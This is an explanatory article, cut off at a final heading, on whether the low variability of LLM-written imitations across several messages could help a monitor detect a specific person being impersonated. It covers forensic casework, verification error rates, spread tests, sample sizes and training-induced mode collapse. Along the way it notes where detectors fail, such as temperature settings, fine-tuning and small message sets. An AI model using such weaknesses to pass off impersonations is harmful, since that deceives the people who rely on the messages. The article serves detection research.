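# Can low output variability reveal when an AI is impersonating a specific person?

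## What does a monitor have to decide, and what evidence does it have?

Authorship impersonation means producing text that readers will take for the work of a particular real person who did not write it. People have long done this by hand. A large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue a passage, can now do it from a few samples of someone's writing. Forensic linguists, who apply the study of language to legal questions, look for impersonation by comparing a disputed text with writing known to be the person's. Most of these comparisons measure how close the disputed text is to the person's usual style. Variation may offer another cue, because people write a little differently from one message to the next, and a model's imitations of them may differ less from each other.

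A murder case from before language models shows what the comparison involves. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie in April 2010 and left Britain within a month. He travelled for the next 31 months and sent her family updates from her own email account, so they believed she was alive and travelling with him, the NZ Herald reported. Because he knew her passwords, the sender's address was genuine, and a relative who doubted the emails had little to go on except the words.

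Two linguists, Tim Grant and Jack Grieve, compared those emails with the couple's earlier writing. *Forensic Authorship Analysis* (Roemling and Grieve, 2024) reports that Jamie normally used few semicolons and Debbie used many. The disputed emails had even more semicolons than Debbie's, but in the grammatical positions where Jamie normally put them. The analysts concluded that he had noticed how often she used semicolons and deliberately used more himself, without noticing how she used them.

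This reasoning depends on the idea of an idiolect, a person's own version of a language, visible in their habits of wording, spelling, punctuation and grammar. According to Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, the idea assumes that each person's habits are distinctive and that they recur steadily enough across texts to allow comparison. Both assumptions are open to doubt. Grant, in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* (2022), notes that much casework requires only that the few people who might have written the text differ from each other, not that every speaker be unique. He also writes that a person's writing shifts with genre, audience and setting, and cites research on company emails which suggests that some people are easier to tell apart than others.

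Stylometry measures such habits by counting, typically very common words such as "of" and "but" and short runs of letters. Grant and Grieve (2022), in *The Starbuck Case*, contrast it with stylistic analysis, in which the linguist draws up a new list of features from the texts of each case. Stylometry tends to use a list fixed in advance. An automatic monitor reading thousands of messages will mostly have to work that way, and a fixed list may well count semicolons without recording their function in the sentence.

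The monitor, whether a person or a program, starts with known texts, which certainly come from the person, and one or more questioned texts, whose author is in doubt. It has to assume that the known texts represent how the person writes. Grant calls this assumption necessary but without foundation, and especially weak when there is only one known text. He cites research suggesting that standard methods perform poorly on texts under about 500 words. The criminal texts that reached the German federal police between 2002 and 2005 averaged 248 words, and many work emails are even shorter.

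### Three tasks that people confuse

Suppose Priya, who works in accounts, receives this from her manager Ellen's address: "Running late, can you push the Hendricks payment through before four; I'll sign the form tonight." *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) gives a fraudulent message in the style of a manager or relative as a typical misuse of these models. Priya could run three kinds of check on the message she received.

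Authorship verification compares the message with Ellen's known texts to judge whether the same person wrote both. AI-text detection estimates whether a language model produced the wording, without reference to Ellen. Authorship attribution picks the most likely author from a list of candidates, such as Ellen, her deputy Tom and her assistant.

If Tom typed the message at Ellen's unlocked desk, an accurate detector will report that a human wrote it, which doesn't help Priya. Verification should reject the message, and attribution should name Tom. If a stranger had a model write the message from Ellen's old emails, the detector should flag it and verification should reject it, but attribution will name one of three innocent people because the stranger is not on the list. If Ellen gave a chatbot the gist and sent its reply, the detector should flag the message and verification may well reject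 it, even though the request is real.

A single tool can also end up doing more than one of these tasks. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, found that two neural verification systems rejected imitations by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. They suggest that these systems may inadvertently be partly detecting AI text. If so, part of the systems' success against impersonators comes from a property that Ellen's own chatbot-written emails would share.

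### How a language model writes, and how it writes as someone

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling, and it is why the same request can produce different text each time.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. If the model gives a token the score *z*, the token's probability at temperature *T* is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). For example, if the probabilities for an email sign-off at temperature 1 are 60% for "Thanks", 30% for "Cheers" and 10% for "Best", they become about 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5, and about 47%, 33% and 19% at temperature 2. As the temperature nears zero, the probability of "Thanks" approaches 100%. Gupta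 and Ishihara set the temperature to 0.7 for all the models they tested, while Zeng and Nini left it at its default, so the variety in both sets of imitations partly reflects a setting that an impersonator could change.

There are two common ways to make a model write as a particular person. The simpler is prompting, in which the user pastes in samples of the person's writing and asks for a new text in the same style. Zeng and Nini had the model rewrite someone else's text in the target's style, while Gupta and Ishihara supplied three product reviews and asked for a review on a new topic. The other is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the person's texts and changes its internal parameters. Fine-tuning takes more data and skill, and both pairs of researchers chose prompting because they thought an ordinary wrongdoer would be more likely to use it. Results from prompting may therefore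 understate what a determined wrongdoer could do.

By default, a model tends towards what Mikros calls statistically "average" patterns, with more standard grammar and fewer of the irregularities that linguists use to recognise a person. The samples in the prompt have to shift it away from these patterns.

### What may lie behind a message

Knowing exactly who chose the words would still not settle whether Priya should pay. Ellen may use an agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks for her, such as answering email. A monitor may then face any of four situations.

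| Source of the message | Who chose the words | Did the person approve? |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | The person | Yes |
| The person with AI help | The person and a model, in any proportion | Yes |
| An agent with permission | A model | Yes, perhaps only in general terms |
| An impersonator | Another human or a model | No |

Grant, following the literary scholar Harold Love, divides authorship into supplying the sources, composing the sentences, revising them and signing off the text as one's own. Different people can do each part. When an agent writes with permission, the model composes and the person signs off. Courts have considered similar arrangements between people. Russia challenged a 50-billion-dollar arbitration award over the oil company Yukos, partly by citing a stylometric analysis that attributed more than half of the award's sections to the tribunal's assistant. In 2020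 the Hague Court of Appeal reinstated the award, holding that the arbitrators' decision to take responsibility for the drafts was what mattered. Grant, who had given evidence against the stylometric analysis, approves of the ruling.

Style is evidence of who composed a text, but only indirect evidence of who approved it. An authorised agent and an impersonator could use the same model with the same samples of Ellen's writing and produce identical emails. To tell them apart, a monitor needs evidence from outside the text, such as a record of what Ellen allowed the agent to do, or a phone call to her. Style is more useful when the person is supposed to have written the message unaided, because a model's involvement is then itself a warning.

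### How to count the mistakes

Most automatic verification methods produce a number. Gupta and Ishihara used a style embedding, a list of numbers computed from a text so that texts by one author lie close together, and measured the distance between pairs of Amazon reviews of about 700 words each. The average distance was 0.197 for two reviews by the same person and 0.371 for two by different people. The two sets of distances overlapped, so any rule for telling them apart makes some errors.

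- **Threshold:** the value at which the decision changes. Theirs was 0.2648, so a pair 0.24 apart counts as one author and a pair 0.30 apart as two.
- **False rejection:** the person's own text is judged not to be theirs. If 50 of Ellen's 1,000 genuine emails land beyond the threshold, the false rejection rate is 5%.
- **False acceptance:** a text by someone or something else is judged to be the person's. Of the imitations by the model Claude Opus, 2.5% fell within the threshold, a false acceptance rate of 2.5%.
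- **AUC** (area under the curve): the chance that a randomly chosen different-author pair lies further apart than a randomly chosen same-author pair. Theirs was 0.961, or about 96 times in 100; guessing would give 0.5.
- **Likelihood ratio:** how many times more probable the evidence is if the person wrote the text than if someone else did. If a turn of phrase occurs in 30% of Ellen's emails and 3% of other people's, finding it gives a ratio of 10.

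A stricter threshold lowers false acceptance and raises false rejection. Grant points out that no principle of linguistics determines where to set the threshold, so the choice depends on which mistake does more harm. A verifier's false acceptance rate also depends on who or what produced the text. At the same threshold, 32.5% of the imitations by another model, Gemini 3 Pro, passed, largely because it had copied whole sentences from the samples. The AUC of 0.961 comes from pairs of human reviewers who were not trying to sound like each other, so it does not measure how well the method works against an imitator.

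The likelihood ratio makes this dependence explicit, because the analyst must name the alternative to calculate it. A habit that Ellen shares with nearly everyone gives a ratio near 1 and is almost no evidence that she wrote the text, however well it matches. Researchers often report the logarithm, as Zeng and Nini do, so that positive values favour the person, negative values favour someone else, and values near zero favour neither. Suppose the alternative is a model that has read Ellen's emails and overuses her favourite phrase, as Starbuck overused the semicolon, so that the phrase appears in 60% of the imitations. The phrase that gave a ratio of 10 against a random colleague gives 0.5 against the imitator, which is slight evidence against Ellen being the author.

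### The hypothesis

A good imitator will reproduce the features that are easy to notice, so a monitor needs a property that still differs when the averages match. One candidate is variation from one text to the next, which linguists already use as a yardstick. In *How text-messaging slips can help catch murderers*, Grant discusses the case of Jenny Nicholl, whose killer, David Hodgson, sent texts from her phone. Pairs of her own messages differed significantly less than pairs with one message from each of them, and the disputed messages were closer to Hodgson's. This method compares within-author spread (how much a style measure varies between texts by one claimed author) with between-author spread (how much it varies from person to person).

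The hypothesis is that an imitation may match a person's average style but vary less around it. Suppose Ellen's sentences average 14 words overall, but those in her hurried emails average 6 and those in her careful ones 25. A model that has learned the overall average might send twenty emails that each average 12 to 16 words per sentence. Any one of them could pass as hers, but as a set they would vary less than her real emails do.

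This claim is narrower than the common complaint that machine prose is monotonous. Zeng and Nini measured within-text diversity, or how varied the words are in a single text, and found that GPT-4o's imitations were more diverse than the target authors' own emails, text messages and tweets. Repetitive wording within a message would therefore have been a poor sign of imitation in these texts. Their result doesn't show whether a series of imitations varies too little from one text to the next.

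People also differ in how consistently they write. From 2,144 reviewers, Gupta and Ishihara picked the 100 most consistent and kept the six most typical reviews by each. For the steadiest of these reviewers, the average distance between reviews was 0.093, less than half the 0.197 for reviewers in general. Some of that gap comes from how the texts were chosen, but a monitor that flagged every set of very similar texts would risk flagging people like these. "Too uniform" therefore has to mean more uniform than the person's own known texts of the same kind, and a monitor needs several questioned messages to measure that.

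## Which kinds of variability can be measured in writing?

Someone who calls a person's messages "too uniform" could mean any of five quantities. Measuring each one requires different data, and an imitation can score low on one and high on another.

| Quantity | What it compares | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Within-text diversity | The words inside one text | One text, long enough for words to recur |
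| Within-author spread | One claimed author's texts with each other | Several texts by that author |
| Between-author spread | Different people's usual styles | Several texts by each of many people |
| Spread over repeated runs | A model's outputs for one prompt | The model, its settings and the exact prompt |
| Change under rewriting | A text and a model's rewrite of it | One text and a model to rewrite it |

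### Diversity inside one text

The type-token ratio is one of three common measures of diversity within a text. It is *V*/*N*, where *N* is the number of words in the text and *V* is the number of different words. Ellen's message about the Hendricks payment has 16 words, and only "the" occurs twice, so the message's ratio is 15/16, or about 0.94.

Entropy measures how evenly a text's words share the space. If the word *w* makes up a fraction *p*(*w*) of the text, the entropy in bits is

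*H* = −Σ *p*(*w*) log₂ *p*(*w*)

In Ellen's message, fourteen words have a share of 1/16 each and "the" has 2/16, which gives an entropy of 3.875 bits. The maximum for 16 words is 4 bits, reached when no word repeats.

Compressed size is the number of bytes left after a program such as gzip has replaced repeated strings with shorter codes. It reflects repeated phrases as well as repeated words. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends the compression ratio, the original size divided by the compressed size. A higher ratio means more repetition.

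All three measures depend on text length. Ellen's message scores close to the maximum because its 16 words leave little room for repetition. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, news articles averaging 452 words had a compression ratio of 2.62, but their first three sentences had a ratio of only 2.37. Zeng and Nini therefore cut all their texts to the same length before comparing GPT-4o's imitations with the target authors' writing. This remedy is crude because adding one shorter text means cutting and rescoring all the others.

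How an analyst applies a formula can also change what it measures. The compression ratios above come from joining all the texts from one source into a single string. If a monitor did this with twenty of Ellen's emails, the ratio would reflect both the phrases she repeats within an email and those she repeats across emails.

Two other terms, perplexity and burstiness, come from AI-text detection. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text's words are to a particular language model. If the model gives the *i*-th of *N* tokens the probability *p*ᵢ, the perplexity is

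exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, not how much it varies. A text in which every token had a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. In *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, a post for the detection company GPTZero, Tian gives the example of a sentence that begins "Hi there, I am an AI". A model would probably continue it with "assistant", so "potato" would give a much higher perplexity.

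Tian uses "burstiness" to mean how much perplexity and writing patterns vary within a single document. GPTZero stopped using perplexity and burstiness in autumn 2023, when it moved to a neural network. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) instead counts how often each word occurs in a text and defines burstiness as the standard deviation of those counts divided by their mean. This figure is high when a few words dominate, so high burstiness means more repetition in this sense but more variation in Tian's.

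Neither version compares one message with another. A monitor could do so by calculating the perplexity of each of twenty messages and seeing how much the values differ. That would be a within-author spread, with perplexity as the style measure.

### Spread from one text to the next

To measure within-author spread, an analyst first gives each text a value *x* on some style measure, such as average sentence length or semicolons per 1,000 words. For *n* texts by one claimed author, with an average of *x̄*, the usual measure of spread is the standard deviation:

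*s* = √( Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² / (*n* − 1) )

With a style embedding, researchers usually average the distances between all pairs of texts (15 pairs for six texts). Gupta and Ishihara picked 100 consistent reviewers, whose averages had a mean of 0.131, about a third lower than for reviewers in general. When each text has only a single value, this approach agrees with the standard deviation *s*, because the average squared difference between pairs is exactly 2*s*².

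Between-author spread applies the same formula to people's averages. If author *a* has the average *x̄*ₐ, and the *A* authors' averages have a mean of *m*, it is

*s*_between = √( Σ(*x̄*ₐ − *m*)² / (*A* − 1) )

Each person has to contribute several texts, because an average from two or three messages contains a good deal of chance error, which makes people look more different than they are.

Spread over repeated runs is a property of a model and a prompt. A researcher measures it by sending the same prompt fifty times and comparing the outputs. It has no human equivalent, because Ellen cannot rewrite an email as if she had never written it before. It also differs from the within-author spread of an imitation, since an impersonator will normally change the prompt for each message. At a temperature near zero, a model gives almost the same answer to the same prompt every time, but its emails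 about twenty different matters will still differ. A monitor that has only the messages cannot measure spread over repeated runs, because it does not have the prompt.

An analyst can measure change under rewriting by asking a model to rewrite the text and counting the changes. One suitable count is the one Shan and colleagues used to record how heavily models had edited human documents. It is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. If a model replaces 30 words of a 100-word email, the result is 0.3. Some AI-text detectors rely on models changing machine-written text less than human text. Like within-text diversity, this measure needs only one message and doesn't show how much Ellen's messages usually vary.

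### Variation within people and between them

Suppose a firm pools everybody's messages and measures semicolons per 1,000 words. The law of total variance divides the variance (the square of the standard deviation) into two parts:

total variance = average within-author variance + variance of author means

In symbols, this is Var(*X*) = E[Var(*X* | *A*)] + Var(E[*X* | *A*]), where *X* is the measure, *A* is the author and E is an average.

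In an invented office, only Ellen and her deputy Tom send messages, and they send equal numbers. Ellen averages 7 semicolons with a variance of 18.5, and Tom averages 1 with a variance of 1.5. The table shows the results of two different ways a model could replace them both.

| Who writes | Average within-author variance | Variance of author means | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellen and Tom | 10 | 9 | 19 |
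| A model that matches each person's average but hardly varies around it | 0.5 | 9 | 9.5 |
| A model that varies as much as they do but averages 4 for both | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The two models' texts have almost the same total variation, although one model makes each person's writing too consistent and the other removes the difference between the people. If a study pools many people's texts and finds less variation in the machine versions, either effect could be the cause.

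A check on Ellen alone can't measure the variance of author means, because it involves only one claimed author. It can detect the model whose writing hardly varies around her average, but it would miss the model that writes similarly for everyone, although comparing averages might detect that one. Evidence that AI makes different people's writing more alike is therefore not, by itself, evidence that twenty imitations of Ellen will vary less than twenty of her emails.

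### How many messages a spread test needs

These figures, also invented, are semicolons per 1,000 words in five messages from each source.

| | Five messages | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellen | 2, 9, 4, 13, 7 | 7 | 4.3 |
| Imitation | 6, 7, 8, 7, 7 | 7 | 0.7 |

The averages are equal, and each imitation falls well within Ellen's range. Only the standard deviations differ, by a factor of about six, which I chose to be large.

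 A real one could be much smaller, and a standard deviation from five messages is only a rough estimate.

Nakagawa, Poulin and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analysis of variation*, set out a way to compare the variation in two groups, which they used to study whether parasites make their hosts' behaviour more or less variable. It works with the natural logarithm of the standard deviation, whose standard error (its typical chance error) depends only on the number of observations:

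SE(ln *s*) ≈ 1/√(2(*n* − 1))

The formula follows from the normal distribution (the bell curve), for which the variance of *s*² is 2/(*n* − 1) times the square of its true value. Taking the square root of *s*² halves the relative error, which divides that error's variance by four and leaves 1/(2(*n* − 1)).

Now compare *n* known texts with *n* questioned texts. The variances of the two logarithms add up to 1/(*n* − 1), so the logarithm of the ratio between the two standard deviations has a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 1). A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to catch a real difference 80% of the time, the true value has to lie another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.80 in all. If the imitation's spread is *r* times the person's, this requires

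*n* = 1 + (2.80 / ln *r*)²

If the imitation has half the person's spread, ln *r* is −0.693 and the test needs about 18 messages from each. If the spread is only 20% lower, ln *r* is −0.223 and the test needs about 160 from each. With five messages from each, the test would reliably detect only a fourfold or larger difference. A single message cannot reveal low within-author spread, because *n* − 1 is zero and the standard deviation is undefined.

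A monitor will often have many known texts and few questioned ones. With unlimited known texts, it would need about 10 questioned messages to detect a halved spread and about 80 to detect a 20% reduction. Small sets also tend to give values of ln *s* that are too low, so Nakagawa and colleagues add a correction of 1/(2(*n* − 1)), which is 0.125 for five messages. Without it, five genuine emails from Ellen would typically look about 12% less varied than her archive.

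These numbers assume that the style measure follows a normal distribution across messages and that the messages are independent. Semicolon rates in short emails are unlikely to be normally distributed, since most will be zero and a few very high. If they had as long a tail as the exponential distribution, the test would need roughly four times as many messages. Messages in the same conversation are not independent, because topic and mood carry over from one reply to the next. Twenty replies in one conversation therefore contain less information than twenty unrelated emails.

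Spread also tends to rise with the average. If semicolons fall at random at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A writer who averages 7 semicolons per 1,000-word message would have a standard deviation of 2.6, and one who averages 14 would have 3.7. Nakagawa and colleagues therefore suggest comparing coefficients of variation, which are standard deviations divided by means. But here the coefficient falls from 0.38 to 0.27, so an imitator who overused semicolons, as Starbuck did, could look too uniform just because of the higher average. For such data, Nakagawa and colleagues recommend a more flexible statistical model that estimates how spread changes with the average.

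### Matching topic, genre, length and period

A spread test can mislead if the known and questioned texts differ in anything besides authorship that affects variation. For example, two-fifths of Ellen's emails might be careful, with 25 words a sentence, and the rest hurried, with 6. This mixture alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 words, even if sentence length never varied among emails of the same kind. Twenty hurried emails from a busy week would look suspiciously uniform by comparison, even though she wrote them all.

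Topic works in a similar way. Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite the same source text for every target author in a collection, so that differences in content could not affect the verification scores. A spread test could not use twenty rewrites of one text, because they would share their content and so vary less than twenty real messages. Zeng and Nini also replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with grammatical labels before running the verification methods that do not use neural networks. This would suit a spread test better, because it removes much of the topic and keeps the grammar.

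Short texts vary more by chance. At a constant rate of 7 semicolons per 1,000 words, chance alone gives the measured rate a standard deviation of 2.6 per 1,000 words in 1,000-word messages and 8.4 in 100-word messages. A chatbot that writes longer emails than Ellen would therefore look steadier than her even if it used semicolons just as irregularly. The period covered also matters because habits, jobs and correspondents change, and three years of known emails include changes that two weeks of questioned emails do not.

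A monitor with a large archive can deal with much of this by drawing sets of Ellen's genuine emails that match the questioned set in number, kind, length and time span, and counting how many vary as little as the questioned set. This method also does not require a normal distribution.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, built a human baseline of this sort into a comparison of models. They split each human text in two, gave a model the first 500 words to continue, and compared its continuation with what the human had written next. This keeps the genre and the starting topic the same. They scored the English passages on six scales devised by the linguist Douglas Biber, each of which combines features that tend to occur together. One scale runs from involved, conversational writing to informational writing. For each scale, the model's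 score is

*b* = average of (second human passage − model's continuation) / standard error of (second human passage − first human passage)

The baseline is necessary because people also shift as they write. In English, the second human passages scored on average 1.5 points lower than the first on the scale from involved to informational. Milička and colleagues then combined the scales into one overall score per model. In English, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has not been trained to follow instructions, did about as well as the human baseline. In Czech, the best model scored close to 40. Because a standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, this score does not mean that the model's shift was 40 times the usual difference between two human passages.

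The benchmark measures average shifts, and a model can match the human average even if its texts vary much less. Milička and colleagues write that continuations much more homogeneous than human texts would also be a failure, but *b* does not measure this. Their plots show a possible case in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1, whose continuations of some quite different texts scored nearly the same, around −30 on the scale from involved to informational. Comparing the standard deviation of the continuations with that of the second human passages could test for this loss of variability. But the texts come from many authors, so the result would combine variation within and between authors. Separating the two would require several texts by each author.

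## Why do language models produce less varied text than people?

Plots by Milička and colleagues show a possible loss of variability in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1, but not in the base version. This suggests that the training applied after the base model causes much of the loss. Researchers call this mode collapse, meaning that the model comes to give a few outputs most of the probability. The software that draws words from those probabilities can then narrow the output further.

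### Learning from many authors

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in text written by many people. The model's loss for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual next token, and training lowers the average loss. This average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 60% of office emails end with "Thanks", 30% with "Cheers" and 10% with "Best", sampling from an ideal model at temperature 1 would reproduce that mixture.

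That mixture describes many writers. If Ellen ends every email with "Cheers", a base model that has never seen her emails would vary its sign-offs more than she does. Pretraining, this first stage, therefore doesn't explain why machine text would be too uniform.

Larger base models even tend to write more varied text than smaller ones. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families write stories that began "Once upon a time". Another model labelled each story's location, genre and six other attributes, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels. Entropy rose with size among base models, but it was much lower in the versions tuned to follow instructions, where it generally fell with size.

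### Fine-tuning on narrow data

Developers next use supervised fine-tuning to make the base model answer requests, training it on example requests paired with good responses. The loss is the same as before, but the examples are far less varied than the original training text. If nearly all the responses end with "Best regards", the model lowers its loss by giving that sign-off nearly all the probability.

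Springer and colleagues distinguish what a response is about from how the model words it. They argue that developers mostly want to change the wording, but ordinary fine-tuning also passes on the examples' narrow range of ideas. In their training runs, models that fitted the fine-tuning data more closely wrote less varied stories, and adding more examples reduced variety further. Larger models can fit the examples more closely, which may explain why they lose more variety during fine-tuning.

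### Preference training

In the next stage, people or other models compare responses, and developers train the model to produce the kind that the judges prefer. In the standard version, a reward function *R* gives each response *y* a score. A penalty discourages the model from moving too far from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from the previous stage. Training tries to maximise

average reward − *β* × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

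Here π(*y*) is the new model's probability of giving response *y*, and π_ref(*y*) is the reference model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) over the new model's responses. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The number *β* sets the strength of the penalty.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine the distribution that maximises this quantity:

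π\*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

*Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, substitute π\* into the objective, which becomes *β* ln *Z* − *β* KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term is fixed, and the second is largest when π equals π\*, because a KL divergence is never negative. For any two responses, the constant cancels:

π\*(*y*₁)/π\*(*y*₂) = [π_ref(*y*₁)/π_ref(*y*₂)] × exp((*R*(*y*₁) − *R*(*y*₂))/*β*)

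Suppose the reference model is equally likely to open an email with "I hope you're well" or "Quick one", the reward for the first is higher by 1, and *β* is 0.25. The ratio of their probabilities becomes exp(1/0.25) = exp(4), so the first opening is about 55 times as likely as the second. If these were the only two openings, an even split would become 98% to 2%. A weaker penalty makes the result more extreme. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which the reward gap is only 0.1 and *β* is 0.001, a value they describe as common. The preferred response is then more than 10⁴³ times as likely.

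This calculation assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, whereas real training stops earlier. It also holds the reward function, the reference model and *β* fixed, and it applies only to this form of the penalty. The reward is for the whole response, so the factor of 55 compares two emails that are identical except for the opening. The calculation shows the direction in which training pushes a model, but it does not predict how a particular chatbot will behave.

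If two responses earn equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same, whatever the value of *β*. Something else must therefore cause collapse among equally good phrasings. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose typicality bias, a tendency of human judges to prefer familiar text. They model the reward as true quality plus *α* ln π_ref(*y*), so when two responses are equally good, the more probable one gets a higher reward. The optimal probabilities of equally good responses are then proportional to π_ref(*y*) raised to the power 1 + *α*/*β*.

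With *α* at 0.5 and *β* at 0.25, the power is 3. The sign-off probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 89%, 11% and 0.4%, as they would if the temperature were set to one third. To check for the bias, *Verbalized Sampling* used 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more probable response more helpful, and the estimates of *α* were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. These estimates depend on the rating scale and use the average probability per token, so they cannot be used directly in the formula with another system's *β*.

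### Cutting off unlikely words

Before drawing each token, the software often discards unlikely candidates. Top-*k* sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Top-*p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With the original sign-offs and *p* at 0.9, only "Thanks" and "Cheers" remain, with probabilities of 67% and 33%. "Best" can never appear, whereas lowering the temperature would make it rarer without removing it.

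In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often these cut-offs would exclude the token a human writer had chosen. They ran fiction, Wikipedia articles and news through five open models. Keeping the top 10 tokens excluded 18% of the writers' choices, and keeping the top 50 excluded 8%. Top-*p* sampling excluded 8% at *p* = 0.9 and 4% at *p* = 0.95. The typical human choice was the model's first or second guess, but the average rank was between 50 and 155 because writers occasionally chose a very unlikely token.

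At an exclusion rate of 8%, a 100-token email would contain about eight tokens that the software could not have chosen at those points. But the five models were fairly small and old, and they had no other samples of the writer's work. A prompt containing Ellen's emails would make her habitual words more probable, so fewer of them might fall below the cut-off.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the loss of variety through Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released copies from each stage of training. They compared 13 models, each with about 7 billion parameters, from three lineages that share one base model.

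- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million worked examples by two other models. The examples included chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Preference training followed, and then reinforcement learning, which here mostly rewarded answers that a program could check.
- **Instruct** started from the fine-tuned Think model and went through the same three stages with different data. Its 2.2 million fine-tuning examples came from more sources and left out the reasoning.
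- **RL-Zero** went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The preference stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The 15 tasks included summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions. For most tasks, the researchers generated 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, with a temperature of 0.6 and a *p* of 0.95.

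They applied four metrics to each set of 16 answers. The first counts distinct words and phrases, adjusted for length. The second is the average distance between sentence embeddings, which work like style embeddings but group texts by meaning. The third, the Vendi score, converts those distances into an effective number of different answers. The fourth uses a classifier to judge whether answers imply or contradict each other. The table shows changes in the average embedding distance as percentages of the base model's average.

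| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety during fine-tuning, which left little for DPO to remove. Instruct regained some variety when it trained on the broader examples, but then lost much more than Think during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to data composition, particularly to Think having only two teachers. The evidence is consistent with this explanation but does not isolate it, because Instruct began from a model that had already collapsed, its DPO data also differed, and no run changed only the number of teachers. The stage that reduces variety may also differ between models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Liu in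 which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it.

RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety, even though its training had no KL penalty and, under the formula, could have led to the most extreme collapse. Rewards for correct code or mathematics rarely favour one wording over another, and training probably stopped well short of the optimum. RL-Zero was also less reliable than Think, scoring 50% to 61% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with Think's 93%.

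The collapse affected meaning more than wording. On average, the 16 answers were equivalent to about 3.4 different answers for the base model and 1.8 for the final Think and Instruct models. In story writing, Think's embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its score for distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A monitor that counted repeated phrases could therefore miss the collapse. None of the four metrics measures habits such as sentence length or punctuation, which a stylometric comparison would rely on.

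Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained on one coding task, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions.

The researchers also tested whether Think's answers were alike because it wrote out its reasoning. They inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each response, so that the model answered directly. Accuracy fell by as much as 32% on the harder tasks, and they conclude that diversity did not recover. Their results for stories and contested questions support this. The distance for stories rose only from 0.199 to 0.245, against 0.540 for the base model. Summaries are an exception. For Reddit posts, the distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the quality of summaries also fell sharply without the reasoning, which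 may partly explain the extra variety.

### Repetition within and between models

Similar repetition appears in many other models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They compared the answers by the cosine similarity of their sentence embeddings, which is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair.

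How remarkable this similarity is depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They selected pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs also had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

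Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors and found almost the same repetition within models, with an average similarity of 0.805. Of the 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% used a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither group measured how often people would do so when given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues dropped a small pilot with paid participants because they suspected that language models wrote most of the answers. These figures don't establish that the models vary less than people, and neither do the Olmo 3 results, which use the base model as the standard.

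### From repeated answers to a series of emails

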